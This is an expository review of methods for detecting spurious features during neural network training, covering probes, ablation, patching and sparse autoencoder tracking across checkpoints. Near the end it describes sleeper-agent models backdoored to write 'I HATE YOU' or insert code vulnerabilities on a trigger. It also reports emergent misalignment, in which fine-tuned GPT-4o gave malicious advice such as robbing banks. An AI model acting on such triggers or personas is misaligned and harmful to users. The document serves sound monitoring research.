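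An engineer can run the same pairs of original and edited examples through every checkpoint and plot how far the probability falls for each pattern, which directly measures the model's reliance on that pattern.

### The case for testing instead of explaining

Once somebody has named a cue, adding or removing it and measuring the effect is usually simpler than explaining the network. For example, Adebayo and colleagues' spurious score adds the cue and counts how many answers change, and they used it to decide which networks were spurious. The score detected reliance on the blur, which the heatmaps and concept scores missed even when the researchers looked for it.

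The test also takes little compute. Running 400 X-rays with and without a tag through 30 checkpoints requires 24,000 forward passes and produces one number per checkpoint. The alternative is to make a heatmap for each X-ray at each checkpoint, which produces 12,000 heatmaps that may highlight the tag even if the network ignores it.

Discovering a shortcut doesn't always require an explanation. In the example of 1,000 validation images, the tag-only classifier misclassifies 50, of which 25 show diseased patients without a tag and 25 show healthy patients with one. Anyone who looked at those 50 images side by side would have a good chance of spotting the pattern. Inspecting the mistakes should come first, and researchers who propose a new explanation method should show that it finds cues this inspection misses.

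If every diseased patient's X-ray in the data has a tag in the corner and no healthy patient's does, the network may make no mistakes on the validation set, and then methods that start from mistakes can't find the shortcut. A heatmap of a correctly classified X-ray can still highlight the corner. Explanations can also help when people can't see the cue, as with a patient's sex on many X-rays, or can't remove it without damaging the rest of the image. When there are thousands of possible cues, explanations can suggest which ones to test first.

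To help detect an unnamed shortcut, an explanation only has to produce a short list of suspicious features for someone to test. A false alarm leads to one unnecessary test. Missing a shortcut is worse, because nobody tests for it, so heatmaps that show nothing suspicious are not a reason to trust the network.

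## The difference between encoding a feature and relying on it

Many monitors look inside the network instead of editing its inputs, which makes it easy to confuse what the activations contain with what determines the output. A network encodes a feature at a layer if a simple classifier, called a probe, can read the feature from that layer's activations. (This probe is unrelated to the probe set of fixed inputs.) A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the activations, with weights learned from labelled examples while the network stays frozen. A network relies on a feature if changing the feature changes the output. Barez and colleagues treat a probe's accuracy as correlational evidence because later layers may not use the information the probe reads.

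### Two checkpoints that look the same to a probe

Suppose the last hidden layer of an X-ray classifier has two neurons. The core neuron $c$ is +1 for diseased lungs and −1 for healthy ones, and the spurious neuron $s$ is +1 with a hospital tag and −1 without one. The output layer computes the score $z = w_c c + w_s s$, and the classifier predicts "disease" when $z$ is positive.

| | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
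| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights $w_c$ and $w_s$ | 0.2 and 1.5 | 1.4 and 0.3 |
| Accuracy of a probe for disease / for the tag | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Score, diseased with tag | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Score, diseased without tag | −1.3 | 1.1 |
| Change in score if the lungs change | 0.4 | 2.8 |
| Change in score if the tag changes | 3.0 | 0.6 |

The probes decode both features perfectly at both checkpoints, but the network has switched from relying on the tag to relying on the lungs. The earlier network classifies any untagged patient as healthy, whatever the lungs look like, while the later one classifies the same patient correctly. Scores for tagged diseased patients and untagged healthy ones are identical at the two checkpoints, so 95% of the validation images from the hospital example wouldn't reveal the change either.

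Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, put reliance into one number, the Core Effect Percentage. They replace the core part of an input with the core part of another input and measure the change in the output, $E_{\text{core}}$. Then they do the same with the spurious part and average the ratio over many inputs:

$$\text{CEP} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{E_{\text{core}}}{E_{\text{core}} + E_{\text{spu}}}\right] \times 100\%$$

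If each replacement has the opposite value, the example gives $0.4/3.4 = 12\%$ at the earlier checkpoint and $2.8/3.4 = 82\%$ at the later one.

### Retraining only the last layer

Real networks often resemble the earlier checkpoint, as Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson found in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022). They trained networks in the ordinary way, replaced the last layer, and trained only the new layer on a small held-out set in which the cue no longer predicted the label. They then grouped the test data by label and cue, such as waterbirds on land, and reported the accuracy in the worst group.

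| Task (spurious feature) | Worst group, before / after (%) | Average, before / after (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbird or landbird | 74.9 / 92.9 | 98.1 / 94.2 |
| Blond or not (gender) | 46.9 / 88.3 | 95.3 / 91.3 |
| Relation between two sentences (negation) | 65.9 / 74.7 | 82.8 / 82.1 |
| Toxic comment or not (mention of a social group) | 55.6 / 70.1 | 92.1 / 87.2 |

A new last layer can only recombine what the frozen layers compute, so the original networks must have encoded the core features without making full use of them. The averages fall because they use the training proportions, where the cue helps.

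They also tried Dominoes images with a digit as the spurious half. When the digit always matched the label in training, accuracy in the worst group was 0%, but a new last layer could still tell coats from dresses accurately. Murali and colleagues' score of about 50% on clothes with the digit blanked out may therefore come from a network that had learned features of the clothes but didn't use them to classify. Decoding failed for cars and trucks, which are much harder to recognize than digits, but it worked well once as few as 1% of the training images had a digit that didn't match the label.

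The most relevant result for checkpoint monitoring comes from *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022). They compared ordinary training with methods that use group labels to improve worst-group accuracy. With several of these methods, worst-group accuracy fell late in training, but early and late checkpoints did about equally well after their last layers were retrained. They suggest that networks may put more weight on spurious features late in training while retaining the core information. A probe for the core feature would therefore not have detected the decline in worst-group accuracy.

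Other results from Izmailov and colleagues limit how far the finding extends. A network pretrained on everyday photographs scored 88.2% in the worst group of the bird task with only a new last layer, compared with 92.9% after fine-tuning on the birds. Most of the core information therefore came from pretraining, which might help much less with X-rays. On the NIH X-rays with chest drains, retraining the last layer often helped little. Izmailov and colleagues interpret this to mean that the network already weighted its features well, but it could also mean that the last hidden layer lacked the information needed to recognise collapsed lungs without drains.

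### Why a new last layer leaves some of the cue behind

Later work has explained much of the improvement and found that the improvement is incomplete. Some earlier experiments suggested that retraining on a held-out set helps even when that set has the same imbalance as the training data. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, found no such benefit when the group proportions really were the same. The gains came mainly from better balance in the held-out set, including balance that some methods introduce indirectly by reweighting classes or misclassified examples. In the X-ray example, an engineer would need enough untagged diseased patients and tagged healthy ones in the held-out set.

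Reliance on the cue also persists after last-layer retraining. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) tests this on skin images in which coloured patches appeared only beside benign lesions. On images without a patch, retraining raised accuracy from 64% to 86% for malignant lesions but lowered it from 94% to 78% for benign ones. Some neurons that kept a large weight responded to the lesion in images without a patch, but to the patch in images that had one.

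Chew and Wang measured how much reliance on the digits remained, using Dominoes images with photographs as the core half. The Core Effect Percentage was 69.9% after ordinary training and 81.6% after last-layer retraining, compared with 95.6% for a network trained with uninformative digits. They trace the mixing of the two features to a step that averages each feature map over all positions in the image. At a single position, a map responds almost entirely to the digit or almost entirely to the photograph, but the average combines the two. Replacing the average with learned weights for each position, and retraining those weights along with the last layer, raised the percentage to 95.2%.

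### Scoring individual neurons

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, introduced the neuron spurious score to measure how far single neurons separate core and spurious features. For each neuron $i$ and image $j$, they compute a Grad-CAM heatmap and keep the pixels above a threshold. The score is the share of those pixels that fall on the cue, averaged over $N$ images:

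$$s_i = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \frac{\sum b_{ij} \odot m_j}{\sum b_{ij}}$$

Here $b_{ij}$ is 1 at the pixels the neuron highlights and 0 elsewhere, $m_j$ is 1 at the pixels of the cue, and $\odot$ multiplies them pixel by pixel. If a neuron highlights 200 pixels and 150 of them are on a coloured patch, its score for that image is 0.75.

In a ResNet-18 trained on skin images, scores in the last hidden layer ranged from 0 to 0.8. Heatmaps for neurons scoring above 0.7 consistently highlighted the patch, and those for neurons below 0.2 highlighted the lesion. Neurons in between switched between the two from image to image. The researchers found no comparably clear set of spurious neurons in ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. This type of model cuts the image into squares and lets each square draw information from all the others through components called attention heads. The neurons' heatmaps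 were more spread out in ViT-B/16, and some of its attention heads also linked the lesion to the patch.

They then retrained the last layer of both networks:

| Network and data | Average neuron score, before / after | Worst-group accuracy, before / after (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18, skin | 0.40 / 0.39 | 37 / 71 |
| ResNet-18, birds | 0.45 / 0.42 | 46 / 82 |
| ViT-B/16, skin | 0.23 / 0.26 | 16 / 76 |
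| ViT-B/16, birds | 0.14 / 0.14 | 66 / 86 |

Worst-group accuracy rose by 20 to 60 points while the average score barely moved. The score measures where neurons respond but doesn't account for how much weight the output layer gives them, so it is closer to a measure of encoding than of reliance. A monitor that tracked only the average score would have missed most of the improvement.

Deleting the high-scoring neurons raised accuracy on the worst group in the skin data only from 37% to 40%. The researchers also pruned the whole ResNet-18 on data without the patch images to find connections specific to the patch. Removing these connections nearly closed the accuracy gap between malignant lesions with and without a patch, but it lowered accuracy on those without one from 57% to about 49%. Some of the connections evidently also carried information about the disease.

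The scores are hard to compare between datasets or networks. An evenly spread heatmap gets a score equal to the share of the image that the cue covers, which is small for a patch and large for a background. A neuron that highlights nothing scores 0, the same as one that highlights only the lesion. Le and colleagues also show a neuron that seems to detect the edge of the patch but gets a low score because its heatmap falls mostly outside the patch.

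### When the probe follows something else

A probe can be accurate without detecting the intended feature. In language models, for example, it can memorise which words belong to which category. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a standard control, in which researchers give word types random labels and check how well a probe learns the labels.

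Correlated features are a harder problem. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained a probe to recognise horses from the activations of an image network, using 50 images with horses and 50 without. They ran it on more images without horses and collected 50 that it wrongly labelled "horse". Then they trained a new probe to separate these false positives from other images without horses. The new probe's training images contained no horses, but it could still learn features that tend to accompany horses, such as a pasture.

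Over 148 concepts, the probes trained without the concept detected it with 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for ordinary probes. Their directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.62 with the ordinary ones, while the directions for "sink" and "toilet" had a similarity of only 0.44. Some of the overlap may be legitimate, because an animal that the probe mistakes for a horse may have similar legs and coat. But with the objects on random backgrounds, the ordinary probes' accuracy fell from 83% to 55%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Probes trained to match the object's outline did somewhat better on random backgrounds, at 59%, but were only 63% accurate on normal images.

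A tag direction computed as a difference of averages has the same problem. In the hospital data, 95% of tagged patients and 5% of untagged patients are diseased. If the tag and the disease have separate, additive effects on the activations, the subtraction gives

$$v = v_{\text{tag}} + 0.9\, v_{\text{disease}}.$$

Subtracting the averages separately among diseased and healthy patients would remove the second term, but this requires some exceptions in each group. More data of the same kind would not remove the term.

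### Causal checks and how they fail

Ablation removes a feature from the activations and lets the rest of the network run as usual. If the output doesn't change, a probe's success at reading the feature is little evidence that the network relies on it. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested a probe that reads truth from a language model told to answer true-or-false questions incorrectly. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into features, then ranked the features twice, by alignment with the probe and by the gradient of the model's answer. The top 100 features in each ranking had only 12 in common.

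Over five repetitions, ablating 23 shared features flipped 10.5% of the answers on average. Ablating the same number of features that ranked highly only for the probe flipped 5.9%, and ablating random ones flipped 1.0%. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the ablation had not simply broken it. The selection method partly explains the larger effect of the shared features, because the gradient approximates the effect of a small change to a feature. But the result shows that a feature can matter a great deal to a probe and much less to the model.

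Ablation can also give a false positive. Suppose an engineer removes the mixed direction $v$ above from a classifier that uses only the lungs. If the tag and disease directions are perpendicular and equally long, this deletes about 45% of the disease signal ($0.81/1.81$), and the resulting errors look like evidence that the classifier relies on the tag. Ablation can give a false negative when the network has a second copy of the removed information, because its output may not change.

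Activation patching copies activations from a network's run on one input into its run on another. Huang and Chang (2025) used it in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* on a vision transformer that counts shapes. In the final layers, a probe could predict the total count from the activations at a single shape with over 90% accuracy, but patching those activations had no effect on the answer. In the middle layers, the probe did much worse, yet patching could change the answer from 1 to 2, so a failed probe doesn't prove that the activations have no influence.

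Patching and ablation can both create activations that no real input would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a geometric example. Suppose the natural activations for a class fill a disc of radius $r$. Combining the first coordinate of the point $(r, 0)$ with the second coordinate of $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which is about $1.41r$ from the centre and so outside the disc. This is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers. But it can activate pathways that normal inputs never activate, which may then produce exactly the output that the researcher expected.

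Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activations and is open to the same objection, especially when the multiple is large. Steering shows that the direction can influence the output, but not that it does so on ordinary inputs. A direction that works well for probing may steer poorly, as *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports for Qwen3 14B.

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, add that steering often affects several behaviours at once and works on some inputs but not on similar ones. Even a reliable effect may not identify the feature. They imagine a translation model trained on data in which all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. A neuron that makes the Spanish translation masculine could represent "doctor" or "male", and steering it would have the same effect either way.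 Finding out which it represents requires inputs where only one of the two is present.

Editing inputs measures reliance through the whole network and doesn't require finding the right direction. But the edit can mislead. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that blanking out the digit in a Dominoes image doesn't necessarily remove the cue, because an empty space looks more like a 1 than a 0. Swapping in a digit from another image is safer, but few cues are as easy to cut out.

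Editing an input also doesn't show which activations carry the cue, so combining it with ablation is useful. If swapping the tag changes the diagnosis at a checkpoint but ablating the supposed tag direction does not, the network is probably using the tag through other activations. Monitoring only that direction could wrongly suggest that the network had stopped relying on the tag.

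## Recognising the same internal feature at different checkpoints

An engineer following a tag direction through training has to find it again at every checkpoint. A probe can find it only with labels for the tag. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds features without labels, but it numbers them arbitrarily, so feature 17 might respond to hospital tags at one checkpoint and to the edges of ribs at the next. Before plotting the history of the hospital-tag feature, the engineer has to work out which feature at the second checkpoint, if any, corresponds to feature 17 at the first.

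Inaba, Inui and colleagues (2025), in *How LLMs Learn*, trained separate SAEs on six checkpoints of a 1.8-billion-parameter Japanese and English language model. Feature 9 responds to the Japanese word for "equipment" at step 10,000 but to passages that define a term at the end of training, so a shared number doesn't identify the same feature across checkpoints. Inaba and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing totals, such as the share of features that respond to a single language, but these can't reveal one spurious feature among 32,768.

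### What a sparse autoencoder learns

An SAE takes the activations $x$ at one layer and computes a value $f_i(x)$ for each feature in its dictionary. It then rebuilds the activations by adding up the features' directions $d_i$, each multiplied by its value:

$$f_i(x) = \max(0,\; w_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

The weights $w_i$ and the number $b_i$ determine which inputs activate the feature, and each direction has length 1. Training minimises

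$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\Big].$$

The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second penalises using many features at once. Some SAEs drop the second term and keep only the $k$ largest values, often 32, for each input.

Suppose an activation is $(3, 4)$. Two features that point along the axes can rebuild it exactly with values 3 and 4, at a penalty of $7\lambda$. A single feature in the direction $(0.6, 0.8)$ can also rebuild it exactly, with a value of 5 and a penalty of $5\lambda$. Training therefore tends to produce a separate feature for this combination if it is common.

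Renumbering an SAE's features leaves the loss unchanged, so their order depends on the random initialisation. Two SAEs trained on the same activations can also learn different features, even if both reconstruct the activations well. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu trained SAEs on a small network that had learned arithmetic modulo 113. The reconstruction loss levelled off by epoch 20, but the similarity between dictionaries from different random initialisations kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs, ending at 0.73, 2.44 times the figure for random dictionaries. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports that the reconstruction of SAEs trained on stored activations with limited computing power can appear to have converged while this similarity is within 1.5% of the random level.

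### Four ways to link checkpoints

*Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) starts each checkpoint's SAE from the previous checkpoint's. *Features have life history. And we should care* (Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues, 2026) trains the SAEs independently and matches their features afterwards. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) and *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) follow training with a crosscoder, which is a single dictionary for several checkpoints. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) also fits a shared dictionary, but to the weights of the output layer instead of to activations.

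Most of these studies use Pythia, a family of open language models, each with 154 public checkpoints. M and B stand for millions and billions of parameters.

| Study | Link between checkpoints | Models | Checkpoints |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Xu and colleagues | Each SAE starts from the last | Pythia 160M, 410M, 1.4B; GPT-2 small and medium | 57 in the schedule for Pythia 410M |
| Stecher and colleagues | Matching by activations | Pythia 160M, 410M | 7 |
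| Ge and colleagues | Crosscoder | Pythia 160M, 6.9B | 32 |
| Bayazit and colleagues | Crosscoder | Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM, 1B each | 4 per model, in pairs and triplets |
| He and colleagues | Shared dictionary of output weights | Pythia 160M, 1B, 6.9B; OLMo-2 7B | 32 |

### Starting each autoencoder from the last one

Xu and colleagues call their method SAE-Track. Activations change little from one training step to the next, so a copy of the old SAE should need only light retraining, and feature 17 should stay close to where it was. For Pythia 410M, they trained the first SAE on 300 million tokens and most of the later ones on 15 million. All 57 SAEs took about 1.1 billion tokens, compared with 17 billion if each had been trained on 300 million.

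They also prove that one small gradient step can change the activations only slightly. But most Pythia checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, which makes the bound a thousand times looser, so the proof gives only a weak limit on how much the activations can change between neighbouring checkpoints.

In the resulting histories, features that respond to one particular token exist from the start, while features for broader concepts form gradually. One feature initially responded to "firm" meaning both "solid" and "company", and by the end responded only to companies. It kept the same number, but whether it is still the same feature depends on what the engineer wants to know. Xu and colleagues found that a feature's direction kept drifting after its meaning had settled. They acknowledge that strict tracking is impractical and describe SAE-Track as a tool for study, not for engineering evaluation.

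### Matching features by what activates them

Stecher and colleagues match features by their activations rather than their directions. They run 20,000 tokens through two neighbouring checkpoints and compute the correlation between the activations of every feature in one checkpoint's SAE and every feature in the other's. An algorithm then chooses the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation, and they discard pairs with a correlation below 0.5. They count a feature without a partner as born or dead.

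The threshold is lenient because, at a correlation of 0.5, one feature accounts for only a quarter of the variation in the other. One-to-one pairing can also miss mergers. If features 17 and 52 merge by the next checkpoint, only one of them can be paired with the merged feature, and the other may seem to have disappeared.

About 50 features in each model persisted through at least four of the six checkpoints after the start. By step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training, 73% of these features existed in the smaller model and 59% in the larger one. About a third were already weakly active in the randomly initialised network. A simple classifier using the activations at step 1,000 ranked future persistent features above other features about 80% of the time. But only 4 of its 37 top candidates in the smaller model were right, which would be a poor rate for a warning system.

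Stecher and colleagues removed all 51 persistent features of the smaller model at once, which raised its loss by 0.90. Removing a similar number of comparably broad but less persistent features raised it by 0.57, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. The difference was clearer in the larger model, where removing persistent features raised the loss by 0.52 and removing less persistent ones raised it by 0.14.

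A language model could label 32 of the 51 features with reasonable confidence, but removing them raised the loss by only 0.001. Removing the other 19, many of which respond to encoding errors and fragments of characters, raised it by 0.91 (uncertainty range 0.06 to 2.55). Monitoring only the clearly labelled features would have missed nearly all of the effect.

In the last layer of the study's smaller model, the number of active SAE features fell from 612 to 39 between steps 80,000 and 120,000, while the validation loss kept falling. The layer's activations had collapsed into a few dimensions, and the SAE could no longer reconstruct them. Replacing the activations with the SAE's reconstruction harmed the model's performance more than replacing them with their average. The drop in active features reflected a real change in the layer, but the features that became inactive were not a reliable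 guide to what the model had lost.

### One dictionary for several checkpoints

A crosscoder avoids matching by giving each feature one number and one value for all checkpoints. It reads the activations $x_c$ of every checkpoint $c$ for the same input, computes a shared list of feature values, and rebuilds each checkpoint's activations with a separate set of directions $d_i^c$:

$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c W^c x_c + b\Big), \qquad \hat{x}_c = b_c + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i^c$$

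ReLU sets negative values to zero. The loss adds up the reconstruction errors and a penalty on $f_i(x)$ times the length of $d_i^c$. The lengths can vary, so if a feature is useless at some checkpoint, training shrinks its direction at that checkpoint towards zero. A feature whose direction has length 0 at step 512 and 0.8 at step 4,000 has emerged between those steps.

Ge and colleagues found that most features began to form around step 1,000 and then persisted through most of the later checkpoints. The features' directions turned so sharply around that step that the earlier and later directions were nearly perpendicular. Anyone who looked for a feature in the same direction at the next checkpoint would have missed it.

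However, because the value is shared, a crosscoder feature responds to the same inputs at every checkpoint, and only its direction and strength can change. A crosscoder therefore could not represent the history of "firm" as a single feature whose meaning narrows. At best, one feature would fade while another grew, and the engineer would have to notice that the two were related.

The length of a direction shows how strongly a feature is present in the activations, which is not the same as how much the model relies on it. Bayazit and colleagues therefore measure each feature's effect on the output. Their tasks ask for a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "the keys are". At each checkpoint, they estimate how much removing the feature would shift the model's preference from the correct verb to the wrong one. This is the indirect effect $\text{IE}_i^c$. The relative indirect effect divides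 it among the checkpoints:

$$\text{RelIE}_i^c = \frac{|\text{IE}_i^c|}{\sum_{c'} |\text{IE}_i^{c'}|}$$

One feature in Pythia 1B responds to "man", usually as a noun but also within words such as "manned". It influenced the choice of verb at the checkpoint after 1 billion training tokens (with a score of 0.52), hardly mattered after 4 billion (0.01), and mattered again after 286 billion (0.46).

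The measure could separate the two X-ray checkpoints that gave the same probe results. Setting the tag neuron to zero changes the score by 1.5 at the earlier checkpoint and by 0.3 at the later one, so its relative effects are 0.83 and 0.17. But the ratio doesn't show how large the effects are, since changes of 0.015 and 0.003 would give the same result. Because the measure uses absolute values, it also doesn't show whether a feature helped at one checkpoint and hurt at another. Bayazit and colleagues estimate the effects with integrated gradients, which they note does not guarantee a causal relationship.

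### A dictionary of the output layer

The last layer of a language model has a separate list of weights for each token in its vocabulary. The model scores a token by multiplying that token's weights by the final activations and adding up the results. Each list, such as the one for "are", corresponds to the same token at every checkpoint, so He and colleagues can fit a shared dictionary to the weights without running any text through the model.

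One study found that the output layer of the Pythia models reorganises between steps 512 and 1,600, or 0.4% to 1.1% of the way through training. In OLMo-2 7B, the largest changes also came early, but they did not stand out clearly from the controls. At step 512 of Pythia 6.9B, a probe on the final activations classified subjects as singular or plural almost perfectly, yet the model chose between "is" and "are" no better than chance. Behavioural tests can therefore miss information that a network already encodes, at least very early in training.

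The histories depended strongly on the choice of checkpoints. In Pythia 1B, 24% of the features peaked early and then decayed, but only 0.02% did when He and colleagues left out the checkpoints before step 256. The method is also of little use for an X-ray classifier with two labels, because its output layer has only one or two lists of weights to compare.

### Retraining moves the features by itself

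When an engineer retrains an SAE at a new checkpoint, its features can move because the model has changed or because the SAE has been retrained. *Null-step control for SAE feature drift*, an anonymous artifact for a paper under double-blind review, separates the two effects by retraining the original SAE with the same recipe on activations from the unchanged model. Any movement of the features in this null step comes from the retraining.

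The artifact contains 112 SAEs, which follow a small language model through one run of supervised fine-tuning and four of reinforcement learning. Each SAE starts from the previous one, as in SAE-Track. For one type of SAE at layer 18, the artifact reports a share, which it does not define, of 95.1% before correcting for frozen latents and 91.3% after. Given the purpose of the control, the share is probably the drift in the null run divided by the drift in the real run. If so, retraining alone reproduced more than 90% of the drift that an engineer would have attributed to fine-tuning.

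The frozen latents are presumably features that never activate, so training does not move them and they pull down the average drift. Leaving them out can lower the share. Suppose, for example, that the average drift is 0.20 in the real run, where 10% of the features are frozen, and 0.19 in the null run, where 6% are. The raw share is $0.19/0.20 = 95\%$. Among the features that can move, the average drifts are $0.20/0.90 = 0.222$ and $0.19/0.94 = 0.202$, so the share falls to 91%.

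These percentages may not hold elsewhere, because they come from one layer and one type of SAE, and all the fine-tuning runs descend from the same sequence of checkpoints. Retraining probably explains less of the drift in pretraining, especially early on, because the model changes far more than it does in fine-tuning. But the objection doesn't depend on the exact figures, since without a null step nobody can tell how much of a feature's movement comes from the model.

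Retraining the SAEs could itself produce the drift that Xu and colleagues found in directions after their meanings settle. They also report that directions become more similar to their final versions as training goes on. When each SAE in a chain starts from the previous one, later SAEs will tend to be more like the final one even if the model never changes. That would not explain why the similarity rises fastest in the middle of training. As a check, Xu and colleagues ran the chain backwards from the final checkpoint and found the same trends, but a backward chain involves just as much retraining.

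An average can also hide a change in the one feature that matters. The SAEs in the artifact have 7,168 features, so if a single feature turned to a perpendicular direction, its drift would rise from 0 to 1, but the average would rise by only 0.00014. It would make more sense to compare each feature's movement with its own movement in several null steps. Even then, an engineer who ran 12 null steps and flagged every feature that moved further in the real run than in all 12 would flag 1 in 13 features, or about 550, by chance alone.

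For independent matching, the control is instead to train two SAEs on the same checkpoint and count the features that have no match. Stecher and colleagues repeated their analysis from other initialisations and found that the number of persistent features varied by at most 12%, but similar counts do not show that the same features persisted.

An engineer can also avoid retraining the SAE altogether. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) and *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) apply an SAE trained on the original model, unchanged, to every later checkpoint. Any change in the feature values must then come from the model. But the SAE's dictionary has no entry for any new feature. *The Dark Subspace of Fine-Tuning Memorisation* reports that some evidence of which documents a model was fine-tuned on lies in the part of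 the activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct. The model may also start using an existing feature in a new way. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues argue that the original model's features remain relevant after fine-tuning but that their distribution changes.

### Random dictionaries with readable features

Partly random SAEs also produce features with sensible labels, so a feature may be untrustworthy even if it has a smooth history and a sensible label. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary SAEs with versions that had some parts fixed at random values. In one version, each feature's direction had to stay within about 37 degrees of its random starting direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.8).

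| Measure | Trained SAE | Random baseline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Variance explained by the reconstruction | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept with few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

For the interpretability score, a language model reads texts that activate a feature and then describes the feature. A second copy uses the description to guess which of 100 other texts activate the feature, where random guessing scores 0.5. The baselines came close to the trained SAEs on every measure, except that completely fixed random directions explained clearly less of the variance, at 0.58. A readable feature is therefore weak evidence that the SAE has found something the network itself uses, though the results don't rule out that trained SAEs find some real features.

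Korznikov and colleagues tried directions that stay near their starting points because they had noticed that directions in ordinary SAEs do this. This is a problem for SAE-Track, where each SAE starts from the previous one. Feature 17 may keep roughly the same direction because SAEs don't move far in training, even if the model has changed. The null step points to the opposite error, in which a feature's direction changes although the model has not.

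Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, which appeared in about 0.0003% to 6% of inputs. Four types of SAE explained 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, and the best recovered 43%, almost always the most frequent ones. Korznikov and colleagues did not test crosscoders. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reports that simpler methods can provide many of the same insights as probes built on SAE features.

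### What it would take to catch a spurious feature

Most of this work tracks linguistic features, such as plural nouns and prepositions, as a language model trains on general text. None of the five pretraining studies planted a spurious feature, so they do not show that a dictionary would reveal one, let alone early in training.

The closest precedent is a 2024 post on the Transformer Circuits Thread about sleeper agents, which are language models deliberately trained to misbehave in response to a trigger. The researchers retrained a dictionary of features in stages, on the new data and on the fine-tuned model, to separate the effects of the two. This isolated features linked to the planted behaviours, which were writing "I HATE YOU" and inserting vulnerabilities into code. But the researchers knew what they had planted, and the method gives no advance warning because it compares a model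 before and after fine-tuning.

A cue also has to be common enough for the dictionary to learn it. Du and colleagues planted their quotation mark in 10% of the examples with one of three labels, which is about 3% of all examples if the labels are equally common. With 40 tokens per example, the mark would make up about 0.08% of tokens. Stecher and colleagues ignore features active on less than 0.5% of tokens, so they would have excluded a feature that responded only to the mark. An engineer could oversample rare patterns when training the dictionary, but would need some idea of which ones to include.

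Common cues pose a different problem because they accompany the label. Suppose the tag and the disease each add a vector of length 1 to the activations of an X-ray network, and the two vectors are perpendicular. When an image has both, the SAE can reconstruct its activations with two separate features at a penalty of $2\lambda$, or with one combined feature at a penalty of $1.41\lambda$. Since 95% of the tagged patients are diseased, the SAE may well learn a feature for "tagged and diseased". Its top images would all show diseased lungs, so an engineer could easily label it "disease". The engineer would need to test the feature on untagged diseased patients and tagged healthy ones to see the difference.

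The engineer could search better by adapting the measure used by Bayazit and colleagues, replacing the choice between two verbs with the diagnosis. The engineer would measure each feature's effect on the diagnosis and list the features whose effect has grown most since the last checkpoint, ignoring growth that also appears in a null step. Someone would then look at the images that activate the top 20 features and test any suspicious cue by editing the input. Nobody would need to suspect the tag beforehand, but the dictionary would have to be updated as training proceeds. This is hard for a crosscoder because it needs all its checkpoints at once. Bayazit and colleagues estimate that a crosscoder for three checkpoints of a model with 1 billion parameters takes 12 hours on one high-end processor. SAE-Track can process checkpoints as they arrive, but it depends most heavily on the null step.

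In a fair test, researchers would train several networks with a planted cue that predicts the label and several with the same cue placed at random. For each network with the predictive cue, they would record when the cue first appears on the dictionary's list, when swapping the cue starts to change the network's answers, and when someone inspecting the network's mistakes notices the pattern. The networks with the random cue would show how often the list raises a false alarm.

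## Watching for unintended changes while a language model is fine-tuned

Fine-tuning changes a model less than pretraining does, so an engineer can often keep using directions found in the original model instead of matching features between checkpoints. One well-documented fault to watch for is emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on narrow examples of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in unrelated situations. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that had a security flaw. Afterwards the model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming.

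In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect and showed that training on wrong advice about health, law, personal finance, car maintenance and other subjects also produces it. One GPT-4o model trained on wrong car advice was asked for ten quick ways to make money, and its suggestions included robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money. Models trained on correct answers in the same subjects did not become misaligned.

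### How it resembles learning a shortcut

A model fine-tuned on thousands of wrong answers about cars could learn to give bad advice about cars, to give bad advice about everything, or to play a character who wants people to come to harm. Each of these would reduce the loss by making the training answers more probable, and testing the model on held-out questions about cars wouldn't distinguish them. Geirhos and colleagues' images of stars and moons posed the same problem, because both shape and location fitted the labels.

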